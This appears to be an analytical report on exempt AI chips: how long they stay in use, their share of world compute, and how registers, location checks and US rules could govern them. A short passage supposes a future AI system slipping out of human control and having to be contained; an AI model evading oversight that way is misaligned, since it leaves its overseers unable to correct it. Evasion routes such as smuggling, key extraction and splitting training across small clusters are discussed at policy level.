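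Shortages of memory and of power both raise rents, but a memory shortage also protects old chips, because factories can't build enough new accelerators to replace them. Old chips are most threatened when new ones are easy to buy but power is short, because each H100 then has to compete with them for electricity. In August Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, expected supply to stay tight until at least January 2028, the end of the company's 2028 fiscal year. The November discounts suggest that it may loosen sooner.

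The price of a used chip shows how long buyers expect it to earn. In September 2026 a seller in China asked 3.4 million yuan for a server with eight H100s, while the highest rent for one in the Yangtze River Delta was 85,000 yuan a month, according to *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* from SMM, a Shanghai firm that tracks metal and computing prices. The price is about 3.3 years' rent, compared with almost 17 years' use for the machine gun. If running costs take a quarter of the rent and buyers want a 10% return, the formula gives d of about 12% a year. That figure combines the risk of failure with the expected fall in rent, and implies that the server's expected earnings halve about every six years. SMM warns that a single quote can't represent the market.

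A Chinese lease offer suggests an even slower decline. In October a company offered 128 H100 servers on a five-year lease at 84,000 yuan a month each, only 3.4% less than a separate one-year quote, according to SMM's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. If both sides expected rents to fall 18% a year, a fair five-year rate would be about 30% below the one-year rate. The customers had not signed, so this was only the owner's asking price. American export controls also leave Chinese buyers with fewer new chips to choose from.

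Burry compares the present boom with the computer-leasing companies of 1968. They spread the cost of IBM mainframes over eight years, while IBM used four. The machines kept working, but rents collapsed when IBM brought out its System/370, and by 1970 the leasing companies' shares had lost about 80% of their value. If GPU clouds fail in the same way, their lenders will sell the chips for whatever they can get. The new owners will have paid less, and under the cash-cost rule they should still keep the chips running as long as rents exceed the cost of power and hosting.

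## How fast older chips shrink as a share of AI computing power

Most exempt accelerators would probably keep running for several years, but they could still become a small part of total computing power if owners install enough new ones. In the formula for the legacy share, e^(−(d+g)t), the attrition rate d and the growth rate g have equal weight, so the larger rate reduces the share more.

### How fast AI compute is growing

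Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated sales, divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's number. By this measure, an A100 is about a third of an H100.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, three times as much as a year earlier. By November 2026, annual growth in that total had slowed to 2.6 times, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In October, Epoch AI reported that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing, but the trend is not statistically significant and may be a lull before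 Nvidia's Rubin chips appear in the sales figures.

Growth in compute comes from higher spending and better chips. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and a dollar buys about 30% more computing power each year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.3 gives growth of about 2.2 times a year, near the bottom of the two to three times that Epoch expects.

Spending can't rise at that pace for long. Epoch expects it to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. For compute to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, spending would have to rise about 1.9-fold a year. After six years it would be around $50 trillion, nearly half of the world's current output. Power is another limit. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that on past trends the leading system in 2030 would need nine gigawatts and cost $200 billion.

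In a reasonable slow case, spending levels off. Compute would still grow, because each year's budget would buy 30% more than the last.

### The share after two, four and six years

A low attrition rate of 2% a year is within the range that failure records support. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a typical chip lifespan of three to six years, and a mean life of three years corresponds to a high attrition rate of 33% a year. This is well above the rates that failure records support, so assuming it favours the claim that chips disappear quickly.

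The simple formula assumes that growth continues unchanged after the rule. If sales growth suddenly slows, the share becomes

legacy share = 1 / [1 + (g + d) × (e^((r+d)t) − 1) / (r + d)]

where g is the growth rate of the stock before the rule and r is the growth rate of sales after it. When r equals g, this reduces to the simple formula. In the slow case r is 0.26, the rate at which something grows 30% a year.

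| Growth after the rule | Attrition | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (total stays constant) | 2% | 96% | 92% | 89% |
| None (total stays constant) | 33% | 51% | 26% | 14% |
| Level spending | 2% | 28% | 13% | 6% |
| Level spending | 33% | 17% | 5% | 1.4% |
| 2.5 times a year | 2% | 15% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| 2.5 times a year | 33% | 8% | 0.7% | 0.06% |

Exempt chips' share of computing power shrinks mainly because total compute grows. With 33% attrition and no growth, they still supply a quarter of all compute after four years. With growth of 2.5 times a year and no attrition, they supply 2.6%. Epoch similarly does not subtract retired chips from the totals it derives from sales data, because it expects them to make little difference while sales grow so fast.

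Past sales show the same pattern. Suppose a government had exempted every accelerator sold up to the end of 2023. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. By the end of 2025, that was about 8% of total AI computing power, even if every chip still worked. The estimates leave out chips sold before 2022 and some manufacturers' earlier sales, so the true share was somewhat higher.

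The A100 is still in use but makes up little of total AI computing power. Nvidia sold about a million A100s and A800s (the version it made for China) in 2022 and 2023. Cloud customers were still paying well above the cash cost for A100s in September 2026, but those million chips made up only about 1.6% of the compute sold by the end of 2025.

The share also depends on how analysts measure computing power. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running AI models that carry out long tasks with software tools) grew 4.6 times in a year, while ordinary compute grew 2.6 times. Newer chips improve on older ones by much more at this work than in rated speed. At those rates, chips that made up the whole stock at the start would supply 15% of ordinary compute after two years but only 5% of the capacity for agentic inference.

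A lawmaker must also decide whether to exempt chips that customers have bought but not yet installed. If installation takes one quarter, only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running; if it takes two, only about 12 million were. Exempting everything sold before a certain date would therefore cover up to two-thirds more compute than exempting only the chips in operation.

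### What a delay costs

If the stock doubles every ten months, a rule that comes two years later exempts about five times as much compute. At the current, slightly faster pace, it exempts more than six times as much.

| Delay | Level spending | Doubling every ten months | 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 2.7 times | 3.5 times | 4 times |
| 2 years | 3.4 times | 5.3 times | 6.3 times |
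| 4 years | 7.5 times | 28 times | 39 times |

The 18 months and four years are the low and high ends of CNAS's estimate of how long it would take to build hardened mechanisms. The table quantifies O'Gara and colleagues' warning about delay. They also conclude that, because lead times are long, engineers should develop the tools before governments know whether they want to use them.

If the stock reaches about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, a rule at that point would exempt all of them. At the current pace of growth, a rule two years later would exempt about 310 million, and 84% of that compute would come from chips sold during the delay.

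Those chips would also be young, because when compute grows 2.5 times a year, half of it comes from chips less than nine months old. If every chip lasted exactly six years, 60% of the exempt compute would still be running five years after the rule, compared with 43% under a constant attrition rate with the same average lifespan of six years. The low attrition rate is therefore a better guide to the first few years.

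Ansari reports an estimate that, after the rule begins, it will take four years for enough of the chips in use to have the mechanisms. If "enough" means 90% of compute, this takes two and a half years at the low attrition rate and the current pace of growth, or nearly five years if spending levels off, so four years is a reasonable middle estimate. Adding development time gives a total of five and a half to eight years from the decision to build the mechanisms until they cover most compute.

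A later rule therefore leaves exempt chips with a larger share of the world's compute in any given year. At the current pace and 2% attrition, their share at the end of 2032 would be 0.4% if the rule began at the end of 2026, 2.4% if it began at the end of 2028, and 15% if it began at the end of 2030.

### What 100,000 exempt chips could train

Even 0.06%, the smallest share in the first table, can be a lot of chips. If a rule exempted 50 million H100-equivalents and owners lost 33% of them a year, 6.8 million would remain after six years, enough for 68 clusters of 100,000.

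The largest AI data centre in the world in September 2024 had 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's whole fleet was about that size at the end of 2023 and had grown to 1.7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

The amount of training such a cluster can do in 90 days is

operations = chips × rated speed × efficiency × seconds

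American export rules rate chips by multiplying their speed by the length in bits of the numbers they handle. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives the H100 a rating of about 15,800, which means 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Training runs reach only part of the rated speed, because chips spend time waiting for data from one another. If the cluster achieves 35%, then

100,000 × 9.9×10^14 × 0.35 × 7.8×10^6 = 2.7×10^26 operations

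The result would be 1.9×10^26 at 25% efficiency and 3.8×10^26 at 50%, so it is accurate to within a factor of about 1.5 either way.

| Comparison | Operations | Days on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Size at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk | 10^25 | 3 |
| Reporting threshold in a 2023 American executive order, since revoked | 10^26 | 33 |
| Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025 | 5×10^26 | About 170 |

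The Grok 4 figure is an estimate from Epoch AI, which lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known. Leading companies have probably trained larger models since then without revealing how much compute they used.

Few organisations could afford this. Renting 100,000 H100s for 90 days would cost about $590 million at the mid-October price of $2.74 per chip per hour. An owner who already had the chips would pay only the running costs, about $150 million at $0.70 per chip per hour. A large company or a government could pay either sum, but a small criminal group could not.

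A government could also build up such a cluster outside the rules. Epoch found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Publicly listed H100 servers cost about $35,000 per chip, so $3 billion would buy roughly 86,000 H100s. The true number would be lower if smugglers charged more, and the trade gap could have other explanations.

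### Better methods on the same chips

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computing. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* puts the gain at about threefold a year, from new training techniques and better data. If a is the yearly gain, a cluster of C chips can do as much after t years as

C × a^t × e^(−dt)

chips could do with the original methods. This number rises as long as the logarithm of a is larger than d. At a threefold gain the logarithm is 1.1, so attrition would cancel the progress only if the average chip lasted less than 11 months.

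At the high attrition rate of 33%, 26,000 of the 100,000 chips are left after four years, but training methods are 81 times as efficient. The remaining chips can train a model that would have needed about 2.1 million H100s at the start.

The threefold figure is uncertain because researchers have to use imperfect tests to judge when two models are equally capable. The companies with the best models also publish little about their training, and Epoch notes that data on their training compute have been limited since early 2025. Some gains may not carry over to old chips, because a new method can need more memory or faster connections than an H100 has. The table therefore also shows slower and faster progress. It gives the time until the 100,000-chip cluster could match, in 90 days, a model that needed 10 or 100 times the cluster's present capacity, assuming 2% attrition.

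| Yearly gain in efficiency | A model needing 10 times as much | A model needing 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.4 years | 6.8 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.3 years |
| 4 times | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |

With 33% attrition and a threefold yearly gain, the times are three and six years. The pace of progress matters more than attrition. A fourfold yearly gain instead of a twofold one halves the wait, while 33% attrition instead of 2% lengthens it by about 40%. An exempt cluster that can't train today's most dangerous model will probably be able to within several years.

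### Governing the moving frontier

Aarne and Petrie (2025) give the main reply to this objection in *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Under this proposal, a separate processor, sealed against tampering, would prove to outsiders what an AI chip has done and could enforce rules on the chip.

Aarne and Petrie accept that reaching a given capability will take less and less compute, but point out that the same advances usually help the largest developers train better models too. Whoever has the most compute should therefore stay ahead. Those developers can use their stronger models to build defences, which makes any fixed level of capability less dangerous over time. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an international agreement probably needs to govern only the most advanced models of the day and doesn't need to keep old capabilities out of reach for ever.

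The growth rates support the first part of this argument. Epoch estimates that the compute used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year. Training efficiency also triples each year, so leading models improve as if their training compute grew 15-fold a year, while an exempt cluster gains only from the efficiency. If the cluster could train a leading model on the day the rule took effect, then five years later it could train a model as capable as those the leaders could train about two years after the rule. Defenders would have had about three years to prepare for a model that capable.

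The lead shrinks if spending on compute levels off. If the compute used for leading models grew only 30% a year, the same cluster would be about one year behind after five years. Slower growth would also leave exempt chips with a larger share of all compute, so it weakens the reply in two ways.

The reply also works poorly in the first years after the rule, when exempt chips make up most of the hardware that frontier developers use. OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. At the current pace of growth, exempt chips would make up more than 10% of all compute for about two and a half years, or nearly five if spending levelled off. During that time, a leading developer could in principle train its best model entirely on exempt chips. Aarne and Petrie list large stockpiles of legal chips as one way to evade an agreement, and want governments to register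 and oversee them.

#### Harms the reply covers

The argument is strongest where a capability is dangerous because few others have it. An army whose model gives it better plans than its rivals loses that advantage once the rivals have a better model, and a company can lose its commercial lead the same way.

Defence against cyberattacks also fits fairly well, because a stronger model can search software for weaknesses and help repair them before a weaker model finds them. Polls by Epoch and the survey firm Ipsos in June and September 2026 showed no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This is weak evidence that defences are keeping up, because three months is a short time and the polls asked individuals, while many serious attacks are on companies and governments.

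Rules at the frontier cover the greatest danger of losing control over an AI system, because the most capable system is the hardest to control. But an exempt cluster could later train a system that is dangerous in the same way, and stronger systems would then have to contain it.

#### Harms it does not cover

Some harms need only a fixed amount of capability and are hard to defend against, however capable the defender's models are. If a model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen, a better model in friendly hands may design a vaccine quickly, but people still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions. O'Gara and colleagues cite OpenAI's October 2024 finding that its o1 model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. If such help became good enough to matter for non-experts, the leaders' progress would not remove that capability.

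Another case is surveillance, where O'Gara and colleagues list the risk that AI strengthens autocratic governments by making it easier to watch the whole population. The people being watched don't have more compute than the state, and a government that can already recognise faces and read messages with exempt chips can keep doing so without newer ones.

The reply also depends on compute-rich developers sharing their defences. They might protect their own customers first, or keep a weakness secret to exploit it. A small country without access to the best models could face attackers who have old chips.

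Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Aarne and Petrie note that even a few compromised devices could be enough to break rules on using or adapting a model, and that someone might need only one to steal a model from a protected system. They think people with small amounts of compute are unlikely to be a serious threat as long as they can't get the most powerful models. But some companies publish their models for anyone to download. In October 2026 Epoch found that the best of these open-weight models was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities. An owner of exempt chips can use such a model without training anything, so defenders have months rather than years to prepare.

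Aarne and Petrie expect that governments could also leave consumer graphics cards out of an agreement, because nobody is likely to train a leading model on home computers scattered around the world, and inspectors would notice if a company bought enough of the cards for a data centre. Some uncontrolled compute would remain even if every exempt data-centre chip vanished. This weakens the case for tracking down the last few thousand old accelerators, but a stock of several million would still be a problem.

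They also admit that small amounts of compute might turn out to be a significant threat. If that happened, recalling consumer cards would probably be impractical, and restricting new ones would do little to stop people who could use the old ones. They think the world would have to rely on intelligence agencies and police forces with their own AI tools.

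## What owners and regulators do with AI chips already sold

Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Stray consumer cards may be a job for the police, but how long the exempt chips in these data centres stay in use, and for whom, depends on what their owners gain by keeping them and on what regulators can withhold or demand.

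### Would exemption make owners keep chips longer?

Exempt coal boilers stayed open because scrubbers made new plants much more expensive, but the simplest mechanisms for AI chips would add very little to their cost. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites research from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, suggesting that rolling out a firmware update for location checks might cost less than $1 million. The checks would also need 100 to 500 reference servers near major data centres, at about $25,000 a year each. Running 500 servers would cost about $12.5 million a year, or about $12.50 per chip if spread over a million chips.

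A tamper-proof enclosure with its own processor would cost more. Aarne and Petrie suggest that their proposal would still be workable if security cost 10% of the chip's price instead of 5%. Adding 10% to the price of a $40,000 chip comes to $4,000. At August's rents, an owner who replaced H100s with B200s would need 6.2 years to recover the price instead of 5.7. That might delay some replacements, but by far less than the eight years in the scrubber example.

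Location checks also don't affect a chip's performance. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes a clause from an earlier version under which the law could not be read as requiring a remote off switch or anything else that hinders a chip's function. An operating licence is more intrusive because the chip stops working when the licence expires.

Buyers' distrust could matter more than cost. China's main internet regulator asked Nvidia whether tracking features could give the United States a way into secure systems, and Nvidia denied that they could, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. A buyer who fears that a foreign government could watch or stop its chips might pay far more than 10% extra for one without such a function. How much more is unknown because buyers have rarely been able to choose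 between tracked and untracked versions of the same chip.

Some distrustful buyers might choose Huawei's chips instead, though Transformer judged them far behind American ones in September 2025. These buyers would not drive up the price of old Nvidia chips, so owners would have no extra reason to keep those chips running. But every Huawei chip they bought would be a new chip outside the American rule.

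### What scarcity has done in China

American export controls offer a rough test of how owners behave when new accelerators are hard to get. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, but none had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, cites an estimate that about 140,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024. That would be about 10% of China's AI training capacity, though higher estimates go up to 40%.

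The Chinese asking price of 3.4 million yuan for a server with eight H100s suggests a large premium. At about seven yuan to the dollar, that is roughly $60,000 a chip, compared with about $35,000 a chip for publicly listed H100 servers. But this is a single quote, and the memory shortage had raised server prices everywhere.

If the quote is close to the market price, Chinese owners have a strong reason to repair their chips. As with a car, an owner would pay for any repair that cost less than the difference in price between a working H100 and a dead one, which could be tens of thousands of dollars. Repairs that need a whole new module are harder, because under an embargo the module has to come from another machine or a smuggler.

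China's leading developers have trained models on newer Blackwell chips despite scarcity, according to research that Will Depue published in November 2026. Before training, software fills a model with pseudo-random numbers, whose arrangement depends on how many processing units the chip has. Hopper chips such as the H100 have 132 units, while Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. Depue found that traces of this arrangement can survive training. Earlier models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had the Hopper pattern, but six newer models from four Chinese companies had the Blackwell one, according to Fakti's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets*. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

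Depue's method can't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the export rules, as Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using* points out. The companies may have rented Blackwell chips abroad. The method shows only which chips a developer used to start training a model, so DeepSeek and Moonshot AI could still be using their Hopper chips for other work. A Chinese H100 owner was offering five-year leases in October 2026, which suggests at least some owners expect to find other work for these chips.

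### What an installed chip needs

Chillers were easy to control because they leaked a gas that their owners could not make. Chips also depend on several things, but most of these are harder for a regulator to use as a means of control.

| What a chip needs | Who could withhold it | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Power | The government where the chip is | Move the chip, or generate power on site |
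| Fast networking | Equipment makers and exporting countries | Keep the existing equipment, or run smaller jobs |
| Drivers and programming tools | Nvidia | Keep using old versions |
| Spare parts | Nvidia and exporting countries | Take parts from other servers |
| Hosting | The host, or whoever regulates it | Find another host, or build a site |

Spare parts are the closest equivalent to refrigerant for AI chips, but chips need them much less often. Without new gas, the example fleet of chillers had to shrink by 12.5% a year. A fleet of chips shrinks by only 1–5% a year if nobody can replace or repair the ones that fail. Even at a constant 5%, half of the chips would still work after almost 14 years. By most estimates, the chips would therefore stop being worth running before an embargo on parts worked.

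Of the things a chip depends on, only electricity stops it at once when cut off. A grid operator could hardly miss 100,000 H100s, which need about 140 megawatts, but might not notice 750, which need about one megawatt. A government can also use data on power use to find chips without cutting them off. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A foreign government has no such control over the Malaysian grid.

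Training a leading model requires fast links between chips, so O'Gara and colleagues propose encrypted connections that could limit how many chips an owner can connect. That would need a new design, so for chips already in use, a regulator could only stop the sale of new switches and cables, and owners would keep the ones they have. The limit would also weaken as researchers get better at training one model across many small clusters, which Barnett lists among the main threats to any rule based on cluster size.

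The offline licence that O'Gara and colleagues describe would work like refrigerant, because the chip would need it and the owner could not make a new one. But exempt chips don't need a licence, and few owners would voluntarily install firmware that required one.

A regulator could require that update, or a location check, as a condition of buying more chips. If total compute grows 2.5 times a year, a cloud company that stops buying has a tenth of its former market share after two and a half years, so it needs new chips much more urgently than parts. Nvidia announced such a condition at the end of November 2026. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, specialised GPU clouds outside the United States must adopt Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where chips are for American government audits. Owners who have all the chips they want,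 or who buy from smugglers, can ignore such conditions.

### Adding location checks to chips in use

Interest in location checks has grown because officials want to know where chips are after installation. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), drawing on an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, compares these checks to Apple's service for finding lost phones. Under the timing method that CSET favours, a chip that answers a server within ten milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because light travels about 3,000 kilometres in that time and the signal has to go there and back. Signals in real networks are slower, so the true distance is usually much shorter.

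A regulator could add this check to many existing chips. Each chip needs a secret key to prove its identity. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the keys are already in its processors. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s, and IAPS estimated that a rollout could take as little as six months. A change to the chip's architecture typically takes two to three years.

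Nvidia's optional location software may not cover older chips. TRT World reported that it would come first to Blackwell chips, and that Nvidia was only exploring support for the Hopper and Ampere generations, which include the H100 and A100. The location check also depends on the owner installing the update and keeping the chip connected.

An owner with physical access might also be able to extract the key, and a correct answer would then no longer prove which chip sent it. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each GPU by small differences in its hardware instead. The method recognised up to 100% of GPUs in small tests, but a national system would have to distinguish millions.

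Location checks also don't show how a chip is used. A chip that stays in an approved data centre passes them even if its owner trains a prohibited model on it or rents it to a prohibited customer.

### Registers, recalls and consolidation

Aarne and Petrie would begin with a census of existing data-centre chips, based on chipmakers' records and any government registers. They expect high coverage because a few multinational companies own most of the chips and already keep records for export controls. A register costs little to run, so they would set its size threshold low, which would let governments extend oversight to smaller chips if those turned out to be dangerous.

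Inspectors would then visit registered chips at random to check that the owner still had them and had not added them to a powerful unregistered cluster. If they check a share p of the chips each year and an owner has diverted n of them, the chance that their sample includes at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Aarne and Petrie use this calculation for spot checks on newly made devices. If inspectors check 1% of chips a year, they have a 10% chance of noticing if 10 chips are missing, a 63% chance if 100 are, and a 99% chance if 500 are. Large diversions are therefore hard to hide even when inspections are rare. The calculation doesn't cover chips that were never registered.

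Aarne and Petrie don't expect a chip census to be complete, because governments could falsify companies' records or run secret data centres. They think a census could reduce the unregistered compute to about the level available from consumer cards. But even a census that covered 98% of 50 million H100-equivalents would miss a million, enough for ten clusters of 100,000.

After the census, they hope to recall "some fraction" of the chips and retrofit them with the sealed processor. This would turn exempt chips into governed ones, but it would be expensive. At $2.74 an hour and 70% use, an H100 out of service for a month loses about $1,400 in rent. Recalling a tenth of a 50-million-chip stock for a month would cost owners about $7 billion in lost rent, not counting the new hardware or transport.

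Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours halting the development of more advanced AI, and wants governments to be able to go further. Under the agreement he describes, states would move every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres and ban training runs above a compute limit. If they didn't trust the monitoring, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. Even chips without governance functions could comply, since an inspector can see that a machine is disconnected, but their owners would lose all the income from them.

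Barnett thinks tracking new chips would be much easier than tracking those already sold, because a few factories make nearly all the new ones. Smuggled chips may leave no formal records, and states may refuse inspections of military sites. Some governments might also stockpile chips before a ban, as importers did with gun magazines before and after the 1994 US ban, so announcing an agreement early could increase the number of chips regulators have to find. Barnett rates losing track of existing hardware as difficult to reverse, and says widespread proliferation might be impossible to undo.

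Consolidation is meant to prevent dangerous models from being built, because a finished model can run on a few chips. Once someone had released one, governments would have to find even very small clusters. Barnett admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and concludes that governments should act early. This is a good argument for a cheap measure such as a register, but a weaker one for consolidating the whole stock, because without some idea of the threshold a government can't tell whether the expense would keep the number of untracked chips below it.

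### What American rules cover

Two American measures bear on existing chips. One was already in force by early December 2026, while the other was close to becoming law.

#### The Chip Security Act

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes that version as requiring location verification. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that it did not force companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown, and that their existing security practices could count as compliance. The Commerce Department would have had a year to write rules on reporting unauthorised movements of chips.

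By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reported that in early December the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed agreed to keep it in the final package. Congress still had to pass that package, which it has done every year for half a century.

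According to Eastland, the final version would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring on advanced AI chips "sent abroad". She does not mention chips that are already abroad. If the law keeps the wording of Huizenga's June amendment, a chip that stays with the same owner in the same data centre will remain exempt for its whole service life.

#### The rule on remote access

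The Commerce Department's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) aims to stop companies from countries of concern from training advanced models on American chips in overseas data centres. The rule requires a licence to supply covered chips to a data centre that gives such companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure used in American export rules. These are companies headquartered, or with a parent company headquartered, in Macau or any of 22 countries, including China and Russia. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, with public comments open until 19 January 2027.

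That is the rated power of about 750 H100s, The Vanguard USA reports. The limit applies to the combined compute of linked data centres, so an operator can't stay below it by dividing compute between them, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). At the 35% efficiency assumed for the larger cluster, 750 H100s would take about 15 months to perform 10^25 operations. The limit therefore makes training a leading model impractical but leaves plenty of compute for running a finished one.

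Some installed chips come under the BIS remote-access rule when their use changes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule applies even to owners who took no part in the original export. If a data centre in Japan bought H100s in 2023 for local customers and now wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, the data centre needs a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the same interpretation.

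Data centres that were already providing that much compute to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions" on new chips. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) that the rule does not make clear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

The department also denies that some of these chips were ever exempt. A rule from October 2023 barred exports "for an entity" based in China, and the department now says this always covered chips in other countries if a Chinese company bought them or used more than half of their compute. It advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks the claim as a retroactive ban. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access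 To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing power, and had supported a bill to give it the authority to regulate this. A court might therefore reject the department's reading.

| Chips already installed | Remote-access rule, in force | Chip Security Act, not yet law |
|---|---|---|
| In the United States | Not covered unless exported | Not covered unless exported |
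| Abroad, renting more than the limit to restricted companies | Licence needed, with 90 days for some existing services | No stated duty while they stay in place |
| Abroad, with no such customers | Licence needed if they start such a service | No stated duty while they stay in place |
| In Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence also needed for a transfer within the country, unless the recipient is American-owned | Possibly covered on transfer |
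| Smuggled into China | Already illegal, with little way to enforce a licence | Same |

If companies file a report, the remote-access rule also exempts compute they use only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

### Costs and gaps

| Measure | Main cost | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Register and random inspections | Small for the register, plus access for inspectors | Smuggled chips, secret sites and falsified records |
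| Recall and retrofit | New hardware and lost rent | Chips that owners don't hand in |
| Consolidation | Moving chips and opening sensitive sites to rivals | Clusters below the size limit and states that refuse |
| Location checks by firmware | Under $1 million, plus up to $12.5 million a year | Chips that can't take the update or whose owners refuse it |
| American remote-access rule | Checks on customers and lost business | Chips in the United States, and access below the limit |

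Almost none of these measures reach smuggled chips in hostile countries, and the owners most likely to misuse a chip are the least likely to register it or install an update. But a register and a location check could together cover most of the exempt compute at little cost, because large cloud companies own so much of it and want to keep buying chips.

That advantage will shrink as the chips age. Barnett wants governments to limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent from large data centres instead, so that the hardware stays easy to find. He is concerned with new sales, but resale can also scatter chips. If a cloud company sells 10,000 old A100s to fifty buyers, inspectors have fifty owners to follow instead of one, and some of those buyers will resell. Workstation makers lost track of their machines this way in the 1990s, within two or three years of launch. A register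 started while the first owners still had the chips could record each later sale.
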